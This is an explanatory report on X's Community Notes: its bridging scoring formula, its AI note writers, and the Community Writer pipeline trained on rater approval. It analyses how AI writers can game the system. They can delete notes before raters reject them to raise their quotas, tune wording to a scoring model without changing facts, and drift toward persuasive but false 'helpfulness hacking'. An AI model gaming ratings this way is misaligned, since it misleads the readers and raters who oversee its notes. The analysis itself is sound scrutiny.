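# Human raters and automated systems in writing and checking fact-checking notes

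## How notes are written, rated and shown

A fact-checking note is a short, sourced correction that appears beneath a social media post containing a false or misleading claim. In Community Notes, the programme run by X (formerly Twitter), enrolled volunteers called contributors write the notes and other contributors rate them. An algorithm with public code then uses the ratings to select which notes all readers of the post see. Twitter began the programme in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched or tested their own versions, and Meta has ended third-party fact-checking in the United States.

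For more than four years, only humans wrote and rated notes in the programme. On 1 July 2025 X announced that outside developers could build AI note writers. These automated accounts propose notes through X's public programming interface but cannot rate notes. The announcement, reproduced in The Week (2025), carried the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a technical account by the staff who run the programme.

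A machine-written note reaches the public only if human raters approve it, so much depends on what the raters add and how closely they look. Miller and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once a note appeared on it. They also cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The 97% figure is encouraging about the raters, but it covers one subject and predates the AI writers.

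### From a request to a status

Suppose a post presents an old photograph of a flood as a picture of yesterday's storm. A reader who doubts it can press a button labelled "Request a Community Note" and suggest a source. Other readers might ask Grok, X's chatbot, in a reply whether the post is true. X treats these replies as a sign that a note would be welcome, though a weaker one than a request. Human writers can write a note on any post without a request.

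X sorts doubted posts into four feeds by how strong the demand for a note is, and AI note writers pick posts from these feeds. One implicit sign of doubt, such as a question to Grok, can put a post into the largest feed, which took in about 24,400 posts a day in June 2026. As explicit requests for a note accumulate, the post moves into smaller feeds, the smallest of which took in about 430 posts a day. Posts with more requests are more likely to need a note, but waiting for those requests takes time. The median post was about ten hours old in the smallest feed, compared with three hours in the largest.

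Human and AI writers must both qualify before they can propose notes. Twitter explained in 2022 that new contributors would start by rating other people's notes, and could write their own once their ratings had matched the eventual outcomes often enough to bring their score to five. Contributors who repeatedly wrote notes that raters rejected could lose the ability to write again. AI note writers are tested automatically. According to X's developer documentation, the operator must enrol an account that does not already belong to a contributor. X then examines the account's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must contain working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. Another model uses past ratings to predict whether each note addresses the claim without adding an opinion, and enough of the 50 must score well.

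None of these checks shows that a note is true. For example, a link can work but lead to a page that doesn't support the note.

Once an AI writer is admitted, human ratings determine how many notes it may write each day. X computes a hit rate, the number of notes that raters accepted minus the number they rejected, divided by all notes counted. Over the usual 14-day window, undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500, the maximum. If raters rejected eight or more of an account's last ten decided notes, its limit falls to two a day. Human writers don't have to meet a hit-rate requirement, and most would fail one. Among their notes that had reached a decision or collected ten ratings, raters accepted 10.4% and rejected 9.0%, a hit rate of 1.4%.

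Our flood note now goes into the same pool as everyone else's. Contributors who open it see a rating form, with purple text that identifies an AI-written note as such, so raters know what they are dealing with. Each rater marks the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can add tags such as "Incorrect information" or "Argumentative or biased language". The algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses:

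- Helpful (in full, "Currently Rated Helpful"): the note appears under the post for everyone on X.
- Not Helpful ("Currently Rated Not Helpful"): the raters have rejected the note.
- Needs More Ratings: the note has too few ratings, or too little agreement across viewpoints, for a decision either way.

The word "currently" appears because later ratings can change a note's status. Miller and colleagues found that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful. Of the notes still in Needs More Ratings in June 2026, 54% had fewer than ten ratings. Notes therefore usually remain undecided. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a policy study from outside the company, describes the same arrangement, in which volunteers and machines submit notes to one pool and people rate them all.

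### The scoring formula

According to X's help page, a note is shown when enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. X applies this rule with a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes found helpful by raters who usually disagree. Under a majority vote, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. The mathematics comes from recommender systems, such as those that predict how a viewer will rate a film from how that viewer and others rated earlier films. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) credits the Netflix Prize competition with making the technique famous.

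The algorithm first turns ratings into numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful. It then models the rating r that rater u gives to note n as a sum of four parts:

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to approve of notes. The second, i_u, is specific to each rater. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes it as leniency, since some people mark nearly everything helpful and others hardly anything. The product f_u · f_n represents shared viewpoint, where f_u is a number inferred from the rater's past ratings and f_n is the corresponding number for the note. If these two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating; if their signs differ, it lowers the rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint accounts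 for. It is the note's helpfulness score, which determines the note's status.

The algorithm has no data on raters' politics. It estimates all the numbers together to find the set that best reproduces people's ratings, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar factors. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the signs are arbitrary, so a positive factor doesn't by itself mean left or right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted a version of the model to 212.9 million public ratings and identified the largest source of disagreement as left against right.

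A toy example shows how the formula separates agreement from partisanship. Set μ and i_u to zero, and take two raters with factors of +1 and −1. If both approve a note, the model has to satisfy two equations:

i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 1

The solution is a helpfulness score of 1 and a note factor of 0. If only the first rater approves, the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0. The solution is then a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a note factor of 0.5, so the model attributes half of the first rater's approval to viewpoint.

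Adding more raters from the same side does not change the score. If nine raters at +1 approve and one rater at −1 does not, the two equations are the same as before, so the score stays at 0.5 even though 90% of the raters approved.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), which reran X's core scorer from the public code, applied thresholds of 0.40 for Helpful and −0.08 for Not Helpful, with Needs More Ratings in between. A score of 0.5 would clear 0.40, which looks odd for a note that one side rejected. Two features of the real system make this less likely. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the live pipeline also requires a note factor strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, so the divided note, which is exactly on that limit, fails. Real raters also have a baseline, μ + i_u. If it is 0.3 for both of our raters, the note that both approve scores 0.7 and the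 divided one scores 0.2, below the threshold for Helpful.

### Why a few ratings are seldom enough

A model with separate numbers for every rater and every note can overfit when data is thin. If a note has only one rating, the model could reproduce that rating exactly by treating the note as either excellent or highly partisan. The standard remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large values. The algorithm minimises the squared gaps between real and modelled ratings, plus 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. A note therefore gets a score far from zero only when that score improves the fit to the ratings by more than it adds to the penalty.

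Goyal and colleagues give the clearest expression for this. Take each rating of a note and subtract the general tendency, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint product. With the viewpoint terms held fixed, the helpfulness score is then:

i_n = (sum of the adjusted ratings) ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

Without the penalty, this would be a plain average. The penalty in the denominator pulls the average towards zero, strongly when there are few ratings and hardly at all when there are hundreds.

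The penalty on scores is also five times the penalty on factors, so when the ratings fit both explanations, attributing approval to viewpoint adds less penalty than attributing it to helpfulness. In the toy example, this effect is larger than the previous one. The table gives the values that minimise the penalised error in that example, with μ and i_u at zero and the rater factors fixed.

| Ratings the note has received | Helpfulness score | Note factor |
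|---|---|---|
| One approval, from a rater at +1 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Ten approvals, all from raters at +1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Two approvals, one from each side | 0.93 | 0 |
| Ten approvals, five from each side | 0.99 | 0 |
| One approval, from a rater at 0 | 0.87 | 0 |

A note that only one side has seen can't score above one sixth, however many people on that side approve of it. The first approval from the other side lifts that limit. A new note is therefore held back less by having few ratings than by the likelihood that they all come from one side.

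The last row of the table shows a weakness. The penalty also pulls rater factors towards zero, so the model treats newcomers as politically neutral until they have enough ratings to place them. When a neutral rater approves a note, the model attributes almost none of that approval to viewpoint, so nearly all of it goes into the note's score. Goyal and colleagues call this prior both a strength and a vulnerability, because a rater with no history resembles an ideal impartial judge. The formula would be easy to exploit on its own, but X also uses other safeguards. Andreou and Sirivianos mention minimum numbers of helpful ratings and a filter based on raters' records, while *Gaming Consensus* lists the detection of groups who rate together and a waiting period in which provisionally Helpful notes gather more ratings.

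Each model in X's pipeline measures differences in raters' points of view along a single dimension. When Andreou and Sirivianos allowed a second, they found one that they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, and it is largely independent of left and right. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. But the present system treats two raters who share a party as having one viewpoint, even if they differ sharply over whether to believe a health agency, so their agreement earns a note little credit.

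### Who writes and who decides

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) should both write notes, that all notes should go into one pool, and that only people should rate them. Three of the nine authors, Miller, Coleman and Baxter, work on Community Notes at X, so the paper is partly a company's argument for its own design.

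The argument for having language models draft notes is that research and drafting are slow, and volunteers can cover only a small part of what circulates. Models can search, compare sources and draft at a scale that no group of volunteers could match. But handing them the whole job would recreate the problem of professional fact-checking, which much of the public distrusts because an authority decides the verdict. Li and colleagues argue that trust in Community Notes depends much more on who rates the notes than on who drafts them. If that is right, a platform can automate the drafting and keep the trust, provided that a varied group of people still decides which notes appear. The platform could also use the ratings to train better note-writing models, which the paper calls reinforcement learning from community feedback.

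This position paper doesn't test the claim about trust. The claim is plausible, but readers might well care if they learned that a machine had written a note, or might lose confidence if the human verdict came to look like a formality.

The paper expects people to remain useful as writers too, and is fairly specific about where:

- Breaking news, when information is scarce and keeps changing.
- Niche subjects that a contributor happens to know in depth.
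- A sense of how readers will understand a post, and so of whether they would value a note on it.
- Noticing what the automated writers overlook, including their biases and whole uses for notes that nobody planned, such as flagging scams or crediting the original maker of a copied post.

Its closing pages also list first-hand observation, such as photographs from a local event, which a language model could check against public sources and use in a note.

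All of these predictions could turn out wrong. A model with live search may cope with breaking news better than the paper assumed in 2025, and a volunteer's deep knowledge of a niche subject is of little use if too few raters know enough to recognise it. The evidence for the predictions is also limited by which posts the machines receive. AI note writers choose posts from feeds, and in June 2026 even the largest feed contained only 73.4% of the posts on which people had written Helpful notes, according to Miller and colleagues. A post with a Helpful note by a person and none by a machine therefore doesn't show that the person saw something the machines missed, because the machines may never have received the post.

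A more basic limit of the list is that nearly everything on it is a skill for writing notes. Li and colleagues defend reserving rating for people mainly on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a diverse public should have the last word. But having the right to decide doesn't ensure that raters check a note first, and Li and colleagues offer much less to show that volunteers are good at catching a machine's mistakes. The risks they list include models learning to write persuasive but false notes, and the volume of notes exhausting the raters.

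### What rubber-stamping would look like

In this report, rubber-stamping means approving machine-written material without a check that could have led to its rejection. A rater who approves a note because it reads well and ends with a link is rubber-stamping, even if the note is correct. A twenty-second approval is not rubber-stamping if the rater opened the source and found that it supports the note.

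The scoring formula gives some protection against raters who mark every note helpful. Such a rater gets a higher i_u, the model's term for leniency, and their approvals then carry almost no information about any particular note. Selective carelessness is harder to deal with. A rater might examine human-written notes properly and approve half of them, but approve every machine-written note without examining it. If this person rates equal numbers of both kinds, their average rating is 0.75, and each unexamined approval counts as 0.25 above that average. That surplus goes into the note's helpfulness score as though the rater had judged the note.

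Bridging guards against errors that follow viewpoint, because those errors show up as disagreement. If raters on the left and the right are equally impressed by fluent prose and a respectable-looking link, their shared mistake looks the same as consensus. The basic model also gives no extra weight to careful raters. Goyal and colleagues note that once it has adjusted for viewpoint, every rater has equal influence on the score. They propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings closely follow the estimated quality of notes. In tests on heavily viewed notes from the months before the 2024 US election, this reached the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings. However, they estimate quality from the crowd's own ratings, so if most raters shared an error, the raters who made it would be given more weight.

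The most direct way to test whether raters check notes is to plant errors. Researchers give raters machine-written notes, some sound and some containing a mistake the researchers know about, and compare the approval rates. If raters approve the false notes about as often as the true ones, they are approving notes without checking them, even if they say otherwise. Including human-written notes with comparable errors would show whether raters are careless only with machine-written notes or with notes in general.

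On the live platform, nobody knows in advance which notes are wrong, so the evidence has to be less direct. An independent fact-check of machine-written notes, including those that didn't reach Helpful status, would show whether false notes get through at the same rate as true ones. The reasons raters give for rejecting notes also help. When raters reject a machine's note and tag it for incorrect information or a source that doesn't support it, somebody probably read the source, whereas they can reject a note for biased language after reading only the note. Records of whether raters opened the links before voting would be better still.

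On its own, the share of AI notes that reach Helpful is weak evidence of how good the notes are or how carefully raters check them. The share could be high because the notes are good or because nobody is checking them. It could also be low without careful checking, since notes that nobody rates stay hidden, as do notes that raters read and doubt.

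## X's Community Writer: human ratings as training data

Each rating helps decide the status of one note and records what a person approved or rejected. A company can train note-writing models on millions of these records, as X does with its own AI note writer, the Community Writer. The Community Writer produced just over half of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026. Careful ratings should improve later machine-written notes, but if raters approve well-written notes that contain errors, those approvals also become training data.

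### A reward built from predicted ratings

Community Writer is trained by reinforcement learning from community feedback, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025. The method adapts reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique for training chatbots in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The comparisons often come from a small group of labellers. Community Notes has ratings from many members of the public, and its scoring formula already places each rater on a scale of viewpoints.

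The proposed training loop has four steps:

1. A language model drafts a note for a post.
2. A reward model predicts how various kinds of rater would mark the draft.
3. The system combines these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, the term i_n in the scoring formula.
4. Training adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write drafts with high expected scores.

The third step keeps the method from turning into a majority vote. Suppose 80% of raters have a factor of +1 and the other 20% have a factor of −1. The reward model predicts that the larger camp would give draft A an average rating of 0.9 and the smaller camp 0.3. It predicts 0.7 from both camps for draft B. The plain average is 0.78 for A and 0.70 for B, so a model trained on averages would learn to write notes like A. For the helpfulness score, ignoring leniency and the penalty on large values, we solve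 the same pair of equations as before:

i_n + f_n = 0.9 and i_n − f_n = 0.3

Draft A's helpfulness score is 0.6 and draft B's is 0.7, so B earns the larger reward.

Li and colleagues borrow the idea of predicting ratings by type of rater from *Supernotes* (2024), in which De, Bakker, Baxter and Saveski combined the existing notes on a post into a single new one. To score the helpfulness of notes that had never been on X, De and colleagues first ran the Community Notes algorithm on all public ratings and kept the resulting numbers. They then asked recruited participants to rate existing notes and used those ratings to estimate each participant's leniency and viewpoint factor. Holding these estimates fixed, they calculated a score for each new note from the participants' ratings of it. Reinforcement learning from community feedback would replace the participants' ratings with predicted ones,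 since no panel of people could rate every draft produced during training.

Li and colleagues also warn that a model rewarded only for its expected score would quickly reach "a safe, bland optimum", an inoffensive style that it then uses for everything. They worry that this would make more expressive notes by human writers seem less valuable and eventually crowd them out. They suggest giving extra reward to notes that are new in style, framing or research, with human-written notes as examples. They leave open how much novelty should count, which is hard to decide because the bonus would also reward unusual notes that don't help the reader.

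There is evidence of this kind of convergence in other sorts of writing. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten language models with stories people had written from prompts on a Reddit forum. The models' stories were consistently more alike, and neither more random sampling nor instructions about what to avoid made them much more varied. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without a model's help. Essays written with a model tuned on human feedback were more similar to each other and less varied in vocabulary and content.

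It's uncertain how much of this carries over to fact-checking notes. Readers want stories to differ, but few would object if two corrections of the same fake photograph read alike. Uniformity would do more damage if it affected the substance of notes, for example if the models repeatedly cited the same few sources or left the same kinds of claim unchecked.

### Which posts get a draft

The Community Writer is the largest working system of this general kind. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that also develops Grok, studied it from 2 to 29 June 2026 and froze its code, models and feeds for those four weeks. The system runs outside the company's internal infrastructure and uses the same programming interface as outside developers' AI note writers.

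The first human input is the demand for notes, which determines the four feeds of posts. X gives more influence to people whose earlier requests often led to Helpful notes. The table shows what each feed contained and how much of it the Community Writer kept. "Coverage" is the share of posts with a Helpful human-written note that appeared in the feed.

| Feed | Minimum signal from users | Posts a day | Coverage | Posts kept by the Community Writer |
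|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests | 428 | 24.3% | 100% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 52.5% | 86.4% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 70.3% | 54.4% |
| XXL | One implicit sign of doubt | 24,389 | 73.4% | 17.1% |

Every admitted AI writer can use the Small feed. To use the Large and XL feeds, an account must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% of them rated Not Helpful. The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes over the past 90 days. Most posts in the larger feeds will never get a Helpful note, so X reserves these feeds for writers that have shown they can choose which posts to write notes on.

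The Community Writer makes this choice with the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will end up with a Helpful note from any writer. X trained it on earlier posts from the feeds, using the raters' verdicts as labels. Its inputs include the post's text, how many people have viewed, liked or shared it, and the author's history of receiving notes. On the XXL feed, the model discards about five posts in six, including about a quarter of those that did get a Helpful note from a person, which lowers coverage from 73.4% to 55.8%.

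A post may lack a Helpful note because it is accurate, because few people saw it, or because raters could not agree, and the training label is the same in all three cases. Miller and colleagues say that the model skips some posts because too few people see them, so a note would probably never collect enough ratings. This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but it means that the Community Writer chooses posts where a note is likely to be rated helpful, and some false posts are not among them.

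### Drafting and filtering

Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, research each selected post and write drafts. Grok 4.20 is a general model that works from a long prompt explaining what makes a good note. CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X, open links, and look at images and video. Either can decline to write a note if it finds nothing misleading in the post or can't find an adequate source.

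Human ratings influence the writing most directly in CN Grok. According to Miller and colleagues, its training drew on what people had found helpful in the past, to improve its research and judgment as well as its presentation. They don't describe the reward or the training algorithm, so it isn't clear whether CN Grok follows the 2025 proposal closely, with separate predictions for different kinds of rater, or uses something simpler. Its prompt also includes the sources that users suggested most often when they asked for a note. These are links to other posts on X, so a reader who has found the original of a doctored image can point the model to it.

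Each model can produce up to three drafts, and a model called ClaimOpinion picks the best. ClaimOpinion also checks trial notes for opinion in the entry test. X built it by training a small language model to predict the tags and statuses that notes receive from raters. It doesn't look anything up, so if two drafts give different dates for the same photograph, it can't check which is right, and its choice depends on how the drafts read.

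The surviving draft then goes through three filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors:

- **Helpfulness Rejector.** This is another customised Grok model, post-trained to predict whether raters will judge a note Helpful. It can search for evidence, and it is more lenient when many users want a note. It is in effect an AI judge of notes, though all it can do is hold a draft back.
- **Recent Context Rejector.** This prompt sets the draft beside 100 recent notes by the Community Writer that became Helpful and 100 that raters rejected or that the system deleted because of their ratings. It blocks drafts that repeat a specific, identifiable mistake.
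- **Screenshot Rejector.** For posts with images or video, this filter compares screenshots of the post with full-page screenshots of the sources. A note that says a picture is out of context must link to a page with exactly the same picture.

The Screenshot Rejector comes closest to a factual check, because it tests whether the source contains the evidence the note claims. The other two predict how raters will respond, although the Helpfulness Rejector may well find factual errors while it searches.

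Across the four feeds, the Community Writer drafted notes for 195,504 posts in the four weeks, submitted notes on 37,570 and reached Helpful status on 3,501. These totals may count some posts more than once, because a post can move from one feed to another. The filters stopped about four in five drafts. Of the posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note, about nine in ten had no Helpful note from it, so the models are far from reliable at predicting human approval.

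The Community Writer can try a post again after a 45-minute delay if it first handled the post within 45 minutes of publication. By then, users may have suggested sources. If a note it submitted has not become Helpful, it can also write a revised version one hour and three hours after the submission. A fourth filter, the Revision Rejector, then checks that the revision adds something, such as a better source, or makes the note clearer. These later attempts succeeded on only 5–6% of the posts where the Community Writer submitted a note.

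The pipeline has no novelty reward like the one Li and colleagues suggested, and several of its parts discourage novelty. ClaimOpinion picks the one of three drafts that is most like notes raters have approved. The Recent Context Rejector draws its examples only from the Community Writer's own output, because X publishes status data with a 48-hour delay. X's separate Collaborative Notes feature has a gate that rejects "stylistically unusual" drafts, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Running two writing models with different training may keep some variety. But when both produce a draft that passes every filter, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's, and it could also submit the Grok 4.20 draft on only a random 10% of posts.

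### Deletion after three ratings

Once raters can see a note, the Community Writer collects its ratings every 60 seconds and passes them to a Deletion Model. This simple statistical model, a logistic regression, estimates the probability that the note will become Helpful. Its inputs are the numbers of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings, along with the tags raters chose. X supplies these counts separately for raters with positive, neutral and negative factors, so the model's estimate can reflect whether the objections all come from one side.

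When a note has five or more ratings, the Deletion Model applies its ordinary threshold. When a note has three or four, the model deletes it only if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail. X trained the model on snapshots of older notes, taken at up to ten points during each note's first 30 ratings, to prepare it for incomplete information. It is still less accurate when a note has fewer ratings.

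Deletion saves raters from spending time on a note that probably won't be rated Helpful. But the Community Writer can delete a note after three ratings, before raters have reached a verdict. Human authors can delete their notes too, and might reasonably do so after three people point out the same mistake. Users still decide which notes become Helpful, but only among those that haven't been deleted, and the Community Writer may delete a note because of a model's forecast.

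### The entry test and the quota

Human ratings also affect admission, because X trained ClaimOpinion on them. According to Miller and colleagues, the entry test requires at least 30% of the trial notes to score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30% to score below the 5th percentile. Since 80% of Helpful notes score above the 20th percentile, the test requires much less than typical Helpful quality.

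Of the 65 accounts that began the test, only five failed the ClaimOpinion quality check. Another 13 didn't submit the required 50 notes, and 15 passed but never published anything. The remaining 32 passed and submitted a note to raters, and 19 of those were still active. Developers can also check how ClaimOpinion will score a draft before they submit it, using a request described in X's *Community Notes* documentation for developers. This can help them improve bad drafts, but it also lets them adjust the wording until the score is high enough, without changing the facts.

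To see how the daily quota works, take an AI writer with 45 Helpful notes, 3 Not Helpful notes and 252 undecided notes that count towards the calculation. Its hit rate is:

(45 − 3) ÷ (45 + 3 + 252) = 42 ÷ 300 = 14%

X allows 50 notes a day plus 30 for each percentage point above 10% when the rate is between 10% and 15%. A rate of 14% therefore allows 50 + (4 × 30) = 170 notes a day. The quota rises faster above 15%.

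| Hit rate | Notes allowed a day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 14% | 170 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

X uses the hit rate over 14 days or over the last 100 notes, whichever is higher. New writers may submit ten notes a day until they have written 20. An account also can't submit more than five times its daily average over the previous 30 days, so our writer could use its full allowance of 170 only if it already averaged 34 notes a day. If raters rejected three of its last five decided notes, the limit would drop to five a day.

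In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker report that 13.07% of all their AI writer's notes reached Helpful status and 1.12% reached Not Helpful. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a hit rate of about 12%.

Deleting notes can also raise the Community Writer's quota. A deleted note still counts in the total, but if the writer removes it early enough, it never becomes a rejection that X subtracts. Suppose our writer had deleted 12 of its 252 undecided notes, all of which raters would otherwise have rejected. Without the deletions, it would have had 15 rejections and a hit rate of 30 ÷ 300, or 10%, which allows 50 notes a day instead of 170. Any AI writer may delete its notes, but only those with at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days can see ratings in real time, so established writers can much more easily delete notes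 before raters reject them.

The quota formula does not account for how hard or important a subject is. Renée DiResta, who built an AI note writer for claims about US elections, describes the consequences in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Her bot started writing about health because it needed more successful notes. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, reached Helpful status, but raters reacted badly to notes on the safety of COVID vaccines. This is one developer's experience, but the incentive applies to every AI writer with a quota. An AI writer can raise its quota by covering easy subjects, and may be limited to a few notes a day if it keeps to bitterly contested ones.

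### Output and use of ratings in June 2026

Over the four weeks measured, the Community Writer accounted for 41% of all proposed notes on X, 52% of Helpful notes and 55% of the views that Helpful notes received. It used 22% of contributors' ratings. These shares imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely as other writers' notes to become Helpful, and that other writers used nearly four times as many ratings per Helpful note.

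Miller and colleagues also report that 29% of ratings on Community Writer notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top human writers. Top writers have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4% and at least ten more Helpful than Not Helpful notes, and only 3.5% of the active human writers qualified. Miller and colleagues argue that raters find it satisfying to see a note they rated go public and may be more likely to stay, but they present no data on retention.

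Better research and writing probably explain some of these large differences. But the Community Writer also chooses posts where a note seems likely to succeed, and it deletes notes that start badly before they collect more ratings. A person who keeps trying to correct a divisive rumour will use up many ratings for little result, which looks inefficient by this measure even if the rumour matters more than a dozen easier posts.

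Speed helps explain the Community Writer's share of views. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first in 60% of cases, not counting notes it later deleted. It was the first AI writer in 95%. Human writers still played a clear part in the programme, since 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal, while 42% had no human proposal.

The comparison with other AI writers is weaker. Miller and colleagues looked at notes that had either reached an outcome or collected enough ratings for one, and found that the Community Writer had a higher Helpful rate than all other AI writers combined. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.037). The combined rate could hide one excellent writer among many poor ones, which a developer would want to know about. The pooled group also took 95% of its notes from the two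 smaller feeds, where a greater share of posts need notes. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they pooled the writers and did not control for running costs or feed size, and they plan a forum for more direct comparisons.

Independent counts support the overall scale. An early Tow Center analysis, reported by Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Most of the AI notes Indicator counted probably came from X, because X's own writer, which uses several accounts, produced 52% of Helpful notes in June. Indicator instead described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

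Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product and one of Miller's co-authors, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on display shows that people value them. The number does show that raters approve of many AI notes, but it also rises when machines submit more, so growth alone is weak evidence of how much people value each one.

Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of Helpful notes from all writers was 86% higher in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer joined, but other things on the platform also changed between those dates. The increase allows a rough estimate of how much other writers now produce. For every 100 Helpful notes a day before, there are now 186. If the Community Writer's share is still 52%, it writes about 97 of them, leaving 89 for human writers and all other AI writers. Human writers wrote all of the original 100, so they would now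 be producing at least a tenth fewer. Some may have lost interest, as Li and colleagues feared, or the Community Writer may be reaching posts before they do, and the totals are consistent with either explanation.

### Training on approval rather than truth

Almost all the training labels in the Community Writer record approval. The Notable Post Model is trained on which posts got a Helpful note, ClaimOpinion on raters' tags and verdicts, and the Deletion Model on which notes later succeeded. CN Grok and the Helpfulness Rejector are trained on similar data. Information about what is true comes mainly from the language models' research and from any checking raters do before they vote.

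There are good reasons to train on raters' approval. Nobody has a database of true verdicts on recent rumours, and a company that wrote one would again be deciding the truth for everyone. A note can also be true but useless, for instance if it corrects a detail that no reader cares about. Helpful status is a better label than a count of likes because it requires agreement across viewpoints. Filtering raters by their records also helps, since X recalculates the scores without those who fail the filter, according to the dataset paper *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025). Raters can also tag a note for incorrect information, and both ClaimOpinion and the Deletion Model use tags.

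Training on ratings can remove only the errors that raters notice. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a factual error, and raters would spot six of these and miss four. If training works perfectly, the model stops making those six errors, and the error rate falls from ten per hundred to four. But raters will catch none of the remaining errors, so approval rates will improve greatly without revealing that the notes still contain mistakes.

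If raters prefer a confident note to one that admits doubt, training on their approval favours confidence even where the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking". They add that capable models might assemble convincing-looking evidence for nearly any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. The Screenshot Rejector offers some protection when a note depends on an image. To catch a note that misreads a statistical table, the system depends on its language models and on raters who open the link.

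The rating process can also reject true notes or leave them undecided. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false claim spread that one candidate had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI writers proposed more than 50 notes against the claim and that none became Helpful, even though there was no shortage of ratings. If such a post entered the Notable Post Model's training data, it would have the same label as an accurate post that needed no note. With enough examples like this, the model would learn to avoid similar rumours, which would make the Community Writer look more efficient.

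X also said in its launch announcement, which The Week reproduced, that feedback from raters could help develop AI that delivers "increasingly accurate, less biased, and broadly helpful information". The June 2026 evaluation supports the claim about helpfulness, at least as raters judge it. But Miller and colleagues did not have independent fact-checkers examine the Community Writer's notes, so their results can't show whether accuracy or bias improved. They were also evaluating their own company's product, and most of the measures of success they chose count approval, speed or ratings saved.

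X has opened part of this system to outside scrutiny by releasing the scoring code, the ratings, the Community Writer's prompts, and the code for training the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model. Researchers could therefore sample notes and check their accuracy, or retrain the Notable Post Model with different labels. CN Grok would be much harder to study. X prohibits developers from using its content or programming interface to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, which appears to rule out building a rival version of CN Grok that is rewarded for verified accuracy and comparing the two.

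## Spam, scams and other gaps that people fill

In June 2026, 41% of the posts on X with a Helpful note had no Helpful note from an AI writer. Miller and colleagues also report that 42% of these posts had no note proposed by a human and 30% had none proposed by an AI. We can use these three figures to divide the posts into four groups.

| Who proposed notes | Which notes became Helpful | Share of posts |
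|---|---|---|
| AI writers only | AI | 42% |
| People and AI writers | AI, and in some cases human too | 17% |
| People and AI writers | Human only | 11% |
| People only | Human | 30% |

The 11% is the clearest sign that people add something as writers. On these posts, an AI writer also submitted a note, but only a person's note became Helpful. This happened on about two in five of the posts where both had tried (11 of every 28). Some of the AI notes might have succeeded with more time, because the count includes notes that the Community Writer itself deleted, sometimes after only three ratings.

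The 30% is harder to interpret, because some of these posts may never have reached an AI writer.

### Posts that never reach an AI writer

AI writers receive only posts that users have flagged or questioned, and even their largest feed did not include 26.6% of the posts that had a human-written note rated Helpful.

People wrote a Helpful note on 41% to 58% of all the posts in the table, depending on how many posts in the second row also had one. Taking 26.6% of those figures gives 11% and 15%. If AI writers kept to the feeds, between a third and a half of the 30% of posts without an AI proposal were posts that no AI writer had received.

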